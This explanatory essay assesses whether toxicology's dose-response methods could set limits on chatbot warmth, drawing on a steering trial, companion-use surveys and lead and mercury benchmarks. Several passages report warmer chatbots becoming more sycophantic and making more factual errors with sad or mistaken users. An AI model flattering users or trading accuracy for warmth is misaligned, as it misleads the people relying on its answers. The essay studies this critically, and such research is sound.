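On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end and also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial with a comparison group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the AI companion.

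Both trials also provide some evidence on uptake. In the smaller one, people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised their bad moods and showed concern socialised more. The researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, so they can't establish whether the perceptions or the outcomes came first.

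### Why time spent can't give a causal curve

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less social contact than lighter users. Fang and colleagues plotted these outcomes against daily minutes, and the graphs resemble dose-response curves. But the researchers randomly assigned only the version and the topic, while participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes.

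People who had less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose more social contact (−0.22). The researchers adjusted for each person's starting level, which helps but doesn't account for events during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, which would look like harm from the chatbot.

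Randomly assigning versions doesn't solve this. The engaging voice added nearly two minutes of use a day compared with text, but it also changed what the chatbot said and how it sounded, so a difference in outcomes could come from the extra time or from those changes. Fang and colleagues compared the versions with time held constant and found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But this compares different kinds of users, because someone who talked for six minutes a day by text was an unusually keen user of that version, while six minutes was about average with the engaging voice.

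Phang and colleagues' data show that usage figures can mislead when people choose how they use a model. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were if anything more emotional. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. A regulator with only the platform data could easily have concluded that voice caused the difference.

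To get a causal curve, researchers have to assign the exposure, as Kirk and colleagues did when they randomised people to single or repeated conversations. They can also take it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who stopped using AI became less lonely relative to a control group. The daily time people reported made no difference to the effect, although the heaviest users should have gained the most if the harm depended on minutes per day. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer improved more. This suggests that exposure may build up over months or years, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and daily minutes of ChatGPT include a lot of time spent on tasks such as spreadsheets.

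A single number may also not be enough to measure exposure. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, with separate measures of how intensively they used the service, how much they used it for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

### How common emotional use is

Recent figures on emotional use differ so much that they can't all measure the same thing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quote the figures below from companies or earlier surveys.

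| Group | Measure | Figure | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Anthropic's Claude | Support, advice or companionship | 2.9% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* |
| UK adults | Weekly use for "emotional purposes" | 8% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* |
| US adults | Companionship | 4% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US adults | Social companionship, at any time | 16% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* |
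| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Regular use of AI "companions" | 52% | *Playing Games with My Heart* |
| Respondents worldwide | Emotional support | 70.5% | *Playing Games with My Heart* |

Much of the spread probably comes from the survey wording. A teenager who jokes with a pirate character on Character.AI every week may well tick "companion" but not "emotional support".

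These figures count people or conversations and leave out how much each person received, so none of them measures exposure. The choice of unit also greatly affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, looking for signs of emotional overreliance, such as distress when the bot was unavailable. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages.

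Surveys that ask only about companion apps will also miss some exposure. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that emotional support often arises by accident, when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a task and the conversation drifts. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that social and emotional use has spread well beyond products designed for it.

### Where chatbots differ from chemicals

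Users help to produce the behaviour they are exposed to. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected more than 30,000 chatbot dialogues from screenshots on Reddit and found that the bots closely mirrored their users' emotions. People tend to post striking exchanges, so the sample isn't typical, but the OpenAI and MIT trial also supports this. The chatbot's messages triggered the classifiers more often when participants had personal topics. Human-like behaviour tends to appear later in a conversation, so longer conversations can also be more intense.

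Multiplying a product's average intensity by its average use can therefore give badly wrong answers. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users talk for 5 minutes a day and get very warm replies 1% of the time, while the other 10 talk for an hour and get them 20% of the time. Multiplying the average share of 2.9% by the average time of 10.5 minutes gives about 0.3 minutes of very warm conversation per person a day. The true average is about 1.2 minutes, roughly four times as much, and each of the 10 heavy users gets 12 minutes.

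A person's exposure can also come from several products. Someone might use ChatGPT at work, Replika in the evening and a Character.AI character in bed, and each company would see only the use of its own product. The same pesticide can also turn up in several foods, but those amounts can simply be added in milligrams. To add Replika's warmth to ChatGPT's, testers would need the common scale from the first premise, and somebody would have to hold the person's records from both companies.

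Those records are private, for good reason, so outside researchers often have to rely on what people post. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 Reddit posts and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. Such descriptions are useful for learning what people complain about but not for measuring how many minutes they spend. Donated logs are better but scarce. Nguyen and colleagues' data came from a survey of 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to share their conversations. Of those 167, 37 sent only screenshots. Only 63 people provided logs with usable timestamps.

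OpenAI could analyse millions of conversations because it already held them. Phang and colleagues tried to limit the intrusion by having no person read the conversations and keeping only the classifiers' labels. But to follow people over time, they had to attach those labels to user identifiers. A permanent monitoring scheme that worked this way would record the days on which each account holder seemed lonely or dependent, and that record could interest an insurer or a divorce lawyer. An app could reduce the risk by keeping the tally on the user's phone and reporting only a weekly total, but software would still have to scan every intimate conversation, which is a serious drawback in a scheme meant to protect vulnerable people.

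### Food is chosen too

Defenders of the chemical model can answer much of this by pointing to food safety. People also choose what they eat and nobody logs their meals, yet food safety agencies manage with surveys and assumptions. The water calculation assumed an adult who drinks two litres a day. Regulators could do the same for chatbots without monitoring the whole population, by asking a panel of volunteers to report their use for a week and basing the limit on a heavy but realistic user. If the guidance value were two very warm messages a day and the heavy user read 200 messages a day, at most 1% of a product's messages could be very warm.

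The reply works because people's choice of their own exposure causes trouble when assessors estimate the dose-response curve, but not when they measure exposure. Assessors can estimate how much fish people eat without knowing why they eat it. The reason would matter if assessors tried to work out the effects of mercury by comparing people who love fish with people who avoid it. A graph of loneliness against chatbot minutes is roughly that kind of comparison. For many chemicals, the curve comes from animals whose dose the experimenter fixed. Rough surveys of exposure are therefore acceptable for chatbots as long as the curve comes from trials that assign the exposure.

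A chatbot may well become warmer when its user is lonely, whereas the amount of mercury in a piece of tuna doesn't depend on who eats it. The description of an assumed user would therefore need to include what the user writes as well as how many messages they send.

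## What the main dose-response trial found

The best evidence for the causal part of the third premise, that exposure has an effect, comes from Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They set a chatbot to five levels of relationship-seeking, meaning warm, self-disclosing and bond-building behaviour, and had about two thousand people talk to it for a month. They assigned the levels at random, so lonely people couldn't choose the warmest version the way they can choose longer conversations.

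The team borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may crave a cigarette that gives hardly any pleasure. Developers typically train chatbots on people's approval of short, isolated conversations, and that approval reflects how much people like a chatbot when it is new. A month-long trial could show whether liking lasts and whether wanting follows it.

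### Turning the warmth up and down

The researchers set the dose by steering Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. They added a steering vector, v, to the original activations in one layer, h, to give h + λv, where λ is the steering multiplier. The trial's settings ranged from −1, the coldest, which subtracts the vector, to 1, the warmest, which adds it.

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one deliberately impersonal. The very warm and the cool reply to the rejected job applicant would make such a pair. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, a fourth graded them, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored well enough. They split longer conversations at each of the chatbot's turns, which gave 16,141 pairs, and held back 245 for testing.

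Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only v. For each pair, it tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(d × β × (W − C))

W is the logarithm of the factor by which steering changes the probability of the warm reply, and C is the same for the cold reply. The direction d is 1 when training adds the vector v and −1 when it subtracts it, which trains the same vector to work both ways. The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If adding the vector makes the warm reply four times as likely and the cold one half as likely, W − C is about 2.08 and the loss is 0.59. A vector that changed nothing would give a loss of 0.69, and training adjusts v to lower the loss.

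The team trained 32 vectors at different layers of two sizes of Llama and picked the one that best balanced control of warmth with coherent replies.

### Steering compared with prompting

The researchers also tried the much easier method of writing instructions such as "be very warm" for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The instructions described levels of warmth matching those used in steering, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10. One unit of λ raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in instructions raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78.

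Steering's bigger advantage is that users can't easily undo it. The team simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through, with requests like "talk to me like we're close friends". Models with prompted personas shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model, at multipliers of 1.5 and −1.5, shifted by less than 0.25. Without this stability, a participant assigned to a cold chatbot could have persuaded it to act like a friend, and the assigned dose would have been a poor measure of the dose received.

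Unsteered Llama (λ = 0) was about as easy to persuade as the prompted models, which makes zero the least dependable of the five doses. Kirk and colleagues therefore mainly compared the warm chatbots (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). Most of the effects below are differences between a chatbot made warmer than usual and one made colder than usual, so replacing a warm chatbot with an ordinary one would probably change less.

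Other research gives mixed support for steering as a way to set a dose. *Psychological steering of large language models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) found that steering changed personality traits more effectively than prompting in 11 of 14 models and that the response was roughly linear. But the traits moved together in patterns that don't match a standard model of human personality. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering works on average, but that the size of the effect varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. Two people at the same λ may therefore have received somewhat different doses, depending on what they wrote.

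The relationship-seeking vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but people with warm chatbots probably still got more agreement as well as more affection. A toxicologist would call this an impure sample. The trial can show the vector's overall effect, but not how much of it comes from sycophancy.

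### Calibrating the dose on 297 people

Before the main trial, the researchers checked that people noticed the steering. Each of 297 participants read three prepared conversations, one cold, one unsteered and one warm, and then talked to a chatbot with the steering multiplier set to one of seven values from −1.5 to 1.5. After each conversation, they gave ratings from 0 to 100 on six scales, including cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. They also ranked sets of replies from most to least relationship-seeking, and held a live conversation with four versions of the chatbot at once.

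The average of the six ratings rose linearly with the multiplier λ, while ratings of how coherent and grammatical the chatbot was showed no significant trend. This makes λ more useful as a dose, because for this model, equal increases in λ produced roughly equal increases in the warmth people perceived.

The team dropped the two extreme settings, 1.5 and −1.5, for the main trial because they made the model noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2 to 5% of normal. If the team had kept the extreme settings, participants might have disliked the warmest chatbot simply because it was less capable.

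### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The main trial ran in the spring of 2025. It enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, at a wage of £12 an hour. The researchers randomly assigned three things:

- **Relationship-seeking:** a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each.
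- **Topic:** emotional matters such as health, work and relationships, or debates about British policy.
- **Memory:** a chatbot with summaries of the person's earlier conversations, or one that started afresh each time.

In a second study, 1,506 people from the same pool had just one session, with the same three random assignments, and answered another survey after a month without the chatbot. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison of one conversation with twenty is observational. The trial therefore gives weaker evidence about exposure than about intensity, which was randomised.

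The table gives the average difference between warm and cold chatbots on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 |
| Engaging | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 |
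| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| AI is actually conscious | +4.93 |

These differences establish that the intensity of human-like behaviour affects people, at least in what they report. Most of the differences are modest. For separation distress, the difference was only six points on the slider, and the typical answer was below the middle. The evidence is weaker for reliance and for sharing personal thoughts than for the other outcomes.

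The memory feature made little difference to most outcomes. People noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory of past conversations at 83.6 with the feature and 33.0 without. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones.

### The warm chatbot lost most of its advantage

After the first conversation, participants found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, or pleasure fading with repetition, but habituation accounts for only about half of the narrowing. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session.

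Emotional topics also made the chatbot a little more engaging at first, but they gave no overall benefit on that measure over the whole month, and people found emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones. People rated warm and cold chatbots almost equally helpful at every stage. A company that picks its chatbot's manner by asking people after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy the warmth a month later.

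### Sadness when the conversations ended

The trial's main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by 1.92 points a week on average across all the chatbots, and each unit of λ added another 0.61 points a week.

Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Until then, "finished this week" had meant a weekend's break. Participants may have become more attached over the month, but they may also have given sadder answers because the question now referred to a permanent ending, or because their paid work was ending too. These last two explanations don't account for the six-point gap between warm and cold chatbots, since everyone answered the same question at the same time, but they weaken the claim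 that attachment kept growing.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, and people may exaggerate it out of politeness. So the researchers added a test of behaviour at the end. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more.

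44% of participants said goodbye. They averaged 65.6 on separation distress, against 35.9 for those who did not, so the two measures seem to measure something in common. Goodbyes were most frequent with moderately warm chatbots, but they were also fairly frequent with the coldest one, and warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings.

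A goodbye was more likely after a month of conversations than after a single one (roughly 44% against 28%, or about twice the odds). Warmth affected goodbyes only in the month-long study. A month with a warm chatbot also raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points relative to a cold one, and a month of emotional topics raised it by 7.50 points relative to political ones, whereas a single session had no detectable effect a month later. This pattern is some of the best evidence in the trial that repetition matters, because participants were randomly assigned to warm or cold chatbots within each study, although they were not randomly assigned between the studies.

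### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages could hide people for whom the two moved in opposite directions. They measured liking by combining daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by a weekly rating of separation distress.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
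|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The researchers call the last pattern a signal of dependency formation. The 23.0% is the rate across everyone in the trial, including people who debated policy with cold chatbots, so it isn't the share that warmth made dependent. To estimate the contribution of warmth, they calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to show the effect. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups. The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points, and also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was 11, a difference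 of about 9 points.

The evidence for the first 23 is weak. The team tested only for an increase in risk and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the plausible range for the difference in risk would extend almost to zero. The evidence for warmth and emotion combined is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

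The classification is also generous because it uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with a real craving. Wanting was measured with only four ratings per person, the last of them taken in the unusual final week. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the average, which was upward for wanting, so a participant who gave the same answer every Friday could be placed in the "rising" group. These problems affect the warm and cold groups alike, so they weaken the comparison between them less than they weaken the headline figure of 23.0%.

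"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues concluded that twelve studies of robots and chatbots fell short of showing either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, a bond involves staying close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated. The Friday question covers only suffering when separated. Participants also had little opportunity to lose control of the habit or let it crowd out other priorities, as they might in an addiction, because they were on a fixed schedule of ten minutes a day.

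The trial also did not include people who spent the month on something other than a chatbot, so some of the rise in wanting might have appeared with any pleasant daily routine, such as the word games in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Kirk and colleagues themselves suggest that heavy use may do harm mainly by displacing healthier activities, as social media does, rather than in the way drugs do.

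### No effect on loneliness or mental health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, emotional health and social health, and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary between people.

The estimated difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. If two groups differed by 0.05 standard deviations, a random member of the better-off group would score higher than a random member of the other about 51% of the time. Using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month therefore made no noticeable difference to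 the average participant's mental health, although this average could hide a serious effect on a few people.

Warm chatbots lifted people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the month. Unexpectedly, people who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved, while those who discussed their emotional lives had stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something more useful. That explanation depends on comparing the two studies, which assumes that similar people joined both.

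The trial therefore gives regulators clear evidence of a causal effect on attachment but not on health. Both are changes in people, but a limit based on a dose-response curve for attachment would be very different from one based on a curve for health.

### A peak at moderate warmth

Of the five settings of λ, the dose, 0.5 produced the highest engagement, attachment, sense of friendship and desire for future AI companionship. At 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it than at 0.5, which complicates any rule that treats more warmth as more dangerous. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + bλ + cλ² + eλ³, with a, b, c and e estimated from the data. For liking and attachment, b was positive, and the squared and cubed terms lowered the curve at high doses.

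The team compares this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood and responds effusively to every message may seem fake. Garbled replies are an unlikely explanation, since the calibration participants found the warm versions about as coherent as the others.

Five doses can't locate a peak precisely. The doses tested on either side of 0.5 were 0 and 1, so the true maximum could be at 0.3 or 0.7, and the shape of the fitted curve between tested doses is an assumption. The shape also varied with the question. Belief that AI is actually conscious rose in a straight line up to the warmest setting. This belief did not change detectably in the single-session study, so it seems to take more than one conversation to change what people think about AI in general.

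### Where commercial chatbots fall on the scale

Commercial chatbots have no steering multiplier, so Kirk and colleagues devised a way to assign them an equivalent. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score every reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. They also scored steered Llama on the same prompts at the trial's five multipliers. They could then assign a model the multiplier at which Llama had scored the same. Chemists use a similar method to estimate a sample's concentration, comparing its reading with those of samples whose concentrations they know.

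The median model of 2025 had a λ of 0.27 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.39), and scores had been rising by 0.95 points a year. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already warmer than unsteered Llama and were moving towards the setting with the largest effects on attachment.

This conversion could let a regulator apply a trial's results to products that nobody can steer, which makes it perhaps the most useful part of the paper for setting limits. However, one judge model did all the scoring, and it was given only single replies, while much human-like behaviour appears later in a conversation. Two models with the same score may also express warmth differently, one through jokes and the other through declarations of affection, and so may affect users differently. The survey stops in 2025, so it doesn't cover the assistants and companions released since.

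### More than ten minutes a day

The team could steer only an open model. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024 and was far smaller than the leading commercial systems even at the time of the trial. Today's chatbots converse much better and could produce larger effects at the same apparent warmth. They could also produce smaller effects if people have grown used to friendly machines.

Participants also used the models little. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes in a month, which someone who talks to a companion for two hours a day reaches in a day or two. Such short sessions could hardly take much time away from friends or sleep. The participants were also paid volunteers from the general population. They used the trial's harm-reporting button only for technical faults, but Kirk and colleagues cite reports of mental health crises among chatbot users as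 a reason to expect worse effects in vulnerable people.

Longer studies exist, but they didn't randomly assign participants. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. In the survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. Both results fit the idea that harm builds up slowly as chatbots displace human contact, which a month of short chats would miss. Unmeasured events in people's lives could also explain both results.

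The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with a newer model, a longer period and more doses around 0.5. The team has released its data and code, so others could start from the same vector and questions. No replication, direct critique or journal version appears to have come out by December 2026, so the curves still come from one experiment with one model.

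## Which effects count as harm

Talking with a warm chatbot for a month made people sadder to see the conversations end than talking with a cold one did, but the two groups' mental health was about the same afterwards. To set a limit from results like these, someone has to decide which changes are bad and how large a change is too large. The fourth premise is that people can agree on this.

Toxicologists call a harmful change an adverse effect. *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* gives the World Health Organization's definition, which is a change in an organism's form, functioning, growth, development, reproduction or lifespan that leaves it less able to function or cope with additional stress, or more susceptible to other influences.

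Many detectable changes do none of this. A runner's pulse, for example, doubles and then settles without injury. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) advises the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on how to tell the difference. It calls a response adaptive if the organism adjusts to an exposure without losing any function. It also warns against treating statistical significance as a sign of importance, since a significant result means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. A large enough trial can detect a change too small to matter. An effect can still be adverse if the damage later heals.

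Some changes matter mainly because of what they lead to. Hardy and colleagues note that in animal studies, a lower birth weight matters if fewer of the young survive. *Moving Upstream*, a workshop report, discusses early changes such as disrupted thyroid hormones and their links to later illness. An effect of a chatbot could therefore be a harm, an early sign of harm, or neither.

### Missing a chatbot and relying on it

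Warmth increased separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but that distress isn't adverse in itself by the toxicologists' definition. People are sad when a holiday ends or a friend moves away, and they still function well. It would be an early sign of harm if the people whose distress increased went on to sleep badly or neglect their work, but the trial doesn't establish that they did.

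Suppose a widower of 74 joins such a trial and gets a warm chatbot. He talks to it for ten minutes every weekday about his garden and his late wife. On Fridays he rates his sadness at 80, and he finds the weekends long. He is one of the worst cases on a curve for separation distress, even though his daily life has improved: he sleeps better than he did before the trial, has started cooking again and rang his sister twice last week.

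Knox and colleagues define harm as being worse off overall than you would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Compared with having no chatbot, the widower is unharmed. But a chatbot that comforted him just as much and also persuaded him to join a bowls club might have done him more good, and his current one would then count as harmful. Yet they also say that failing to benefit someone isn't a harm, and the bowls club looks like a missed benefit. Using the second comparison would also require someone to decide which design is the responsible one.

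The meaning of his sadness could also change over time. *Enabling novel paradigms*, which is about safety tests for chemicals and drugs, points out that whether a response is adaptive or adverse may depend on the dose or duration. After a month, an 80 on Friday may mean that he enjoys the company, but after two years it may mean that he no longer rings his sister. Benefits can also fade. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions. Depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

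A limit based on sadness alone would make the widower's chatbot colder so that he wouldn't miss it. Researchers could avoid this by counting someone as a case only if their distress is high and their health or social contact has also got worse, which would exclude the widower. But fewer people would meet both conditions, so the trials would have to be larger.

Reliance comes closer to meeting the definition because of the part about additional stress. Someone who consults a chatbot before every difficult phone call may manage well until the service goes down or the company changes the model. Similarly, according to EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Lead in Food* (2010), kidneys have so much spare capacity that they can lose up to half of their filtering ability without a measurable change in a standard marker. A questionnaire that people fill in while they still have the chatbot could likewise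 miss a lost ability to cope alone. Researchers would have to take the chatbot away and see how people manage. Until someone does, assessors should treat reliance as a possible early sign of harm rather than as harm in itself, since plenty of people rely on their glasses without being harmed.

### Loneliness and time with other people

Lasting loneliness is probably the least controversial candidate harm. People who feel it want it to stop, and standard questionnaires measure it. But the randomised trials of warmth and companionship have found no clear average effect on loneliness, although people who stopped using AI altogether became less lonely.

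Losing human contact is harder to classify because seeing less of friends is usually bad, but seeing less of a bullying brother may not be. Assessors could treat it as an early sign of loneliness, but Knox and colleagues list a decline in human relationships among the harms that may be bad in themselves. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which those who received uncritical agreement from an AI found later dealings with other people more effortful and were less satisfied with their offline social lives. That could be an early step towards withdrawal, though people who find others hard work do not necessarily see less of them.

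### False beliefs about the model

Warm chatbots also made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. The toxicological definition does not obviously cover this effect, because a person can be wrong about machines without any damage to their health. Knox and colleagues include deception in their list of basic harms and define it as being led to believe something false by another's wilful misrepresentation. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a deception can harm people who never suffer from it.

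Some of these beliefs are also more clearly false than others. A chatbot's claim to have had a childhood is false, whereas people still dispute whether AI could be conscious. Freire and colleagues argue for separately judging each capacity that people attribute to AI. A regulator could therefore count belief in the childhood as an error without deciding whether AI is conscious. Either belief would be an early sign of harm if it led someone to hand over their savings or follow bad advice. The evidence on advice fits this view poorly, because the people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment took slightly less of its advice.

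### Warmer models make more mistakes

Warmth can also make the advice itself worse. The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The team asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions.

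| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher, or about one extra mistake in every 13 questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the overall average, so the averages are safer to use.

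Any extra training can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The effect on their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

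The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test. In the steering trial, Kirk and colleagues used standard tests to check that warmth had not made their model less capable, so their warm chatbots may have made extra mistakes that those tests couldn't detect.

A wrong answer about a medicine is a fault in the model's output, and it becomes an adverse effect only when a person acts on it. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for that, since testers could check accuracy directly, using simulated users who are sad or mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues compared accuracy at only two levels of warmth, which isn't enough for a dose-response curve. They also suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might keep a model both warm and accurate, although nobody knows yet whether it would.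 If it does, limiting warmth would be a roundabout way to prevent errors.

### Lead, mercury and traffic noise

Setting a limit from questionnaires and test scores may sound far-fetched, but official bodies have already derived numbers from psychological outcomes in people.

| Exposure | Outcome | Size of effect chosen | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead (EFSA) | Children's IQ | Loss of one point | 12 micrograms per litre of blood |
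| Methylmercury (US Environmental Protection Agency) | Children's scores on several psychological tests | 5% more children with abnormally low scores | 46 to 79 parts per billion in the mother's blood |
| Road traffic noise (World Health Organization) | Annoyance | 10% of people highly annoyed | 53 decibels |

For lead, EFSA commissioned *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* from the University of Copenhagen, which used data on individual children from seven studies. A cautious estimate of the blood level that lowers a child's IQ by one point is 12 micrograms of lead per litre. EFSA calculated that a child would reach this level by eating 0.5 micrograms of lead per kilogram of body weight a day.

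One IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation, and a child's score can easily vary by more than that between two sittings. The Oxford Lead Symposium proceedings equate it with 0.04 of a grade point in SATs, the tests taken in English schools. According to the proceedings, EFSA chose such a small effect because it was concerned that losing a point could affect a whole population's socioeconomic status and productivity. EFSA likewise chose a 1% rise in blood pressure because it would mean more heart disease across the population.

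EFSA did not call any intake of lead tolerable, because it found no evidence of a threshold. It compared the 0.5 micrograms with children's intake from food, which for the average one- to three-year-old was 1.1 to 3.1 micrograms, or two to six times as much. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the effects of lead on maternal health* explains that, because one IQ point is a small effect, EFSA considered that a tenth of the 0.5 micrograms should carry no appreciable risk of a clinically significant loss. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) has continued to use EFSA's figure.

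People take in methylmercury, a form of mercury, mainly from fish. EPA's *Chemical Assessment Summary* bases its value on tests of seven-year-olds whose mothers had been exposed. The range in the table comes from using different tests. *Methods and Rationale for Derivation of a Reference Dose for Methylmercury* (Rice, Schoeny and Mahaffey, 2003) explains that the agency took its benchmark analyses from a National Research Council panel, which considered studies from the Faroe Islands, the Seychelles and New Zealand. The panel treated a score as abnormal if it fell in the range of the lowest 5% of unexposed children. The chosen effect was a doubling of that share, from 5% to 10%. The cut-off is a statistical convention and doesn't mark the score at which a child begins to struggle at school.

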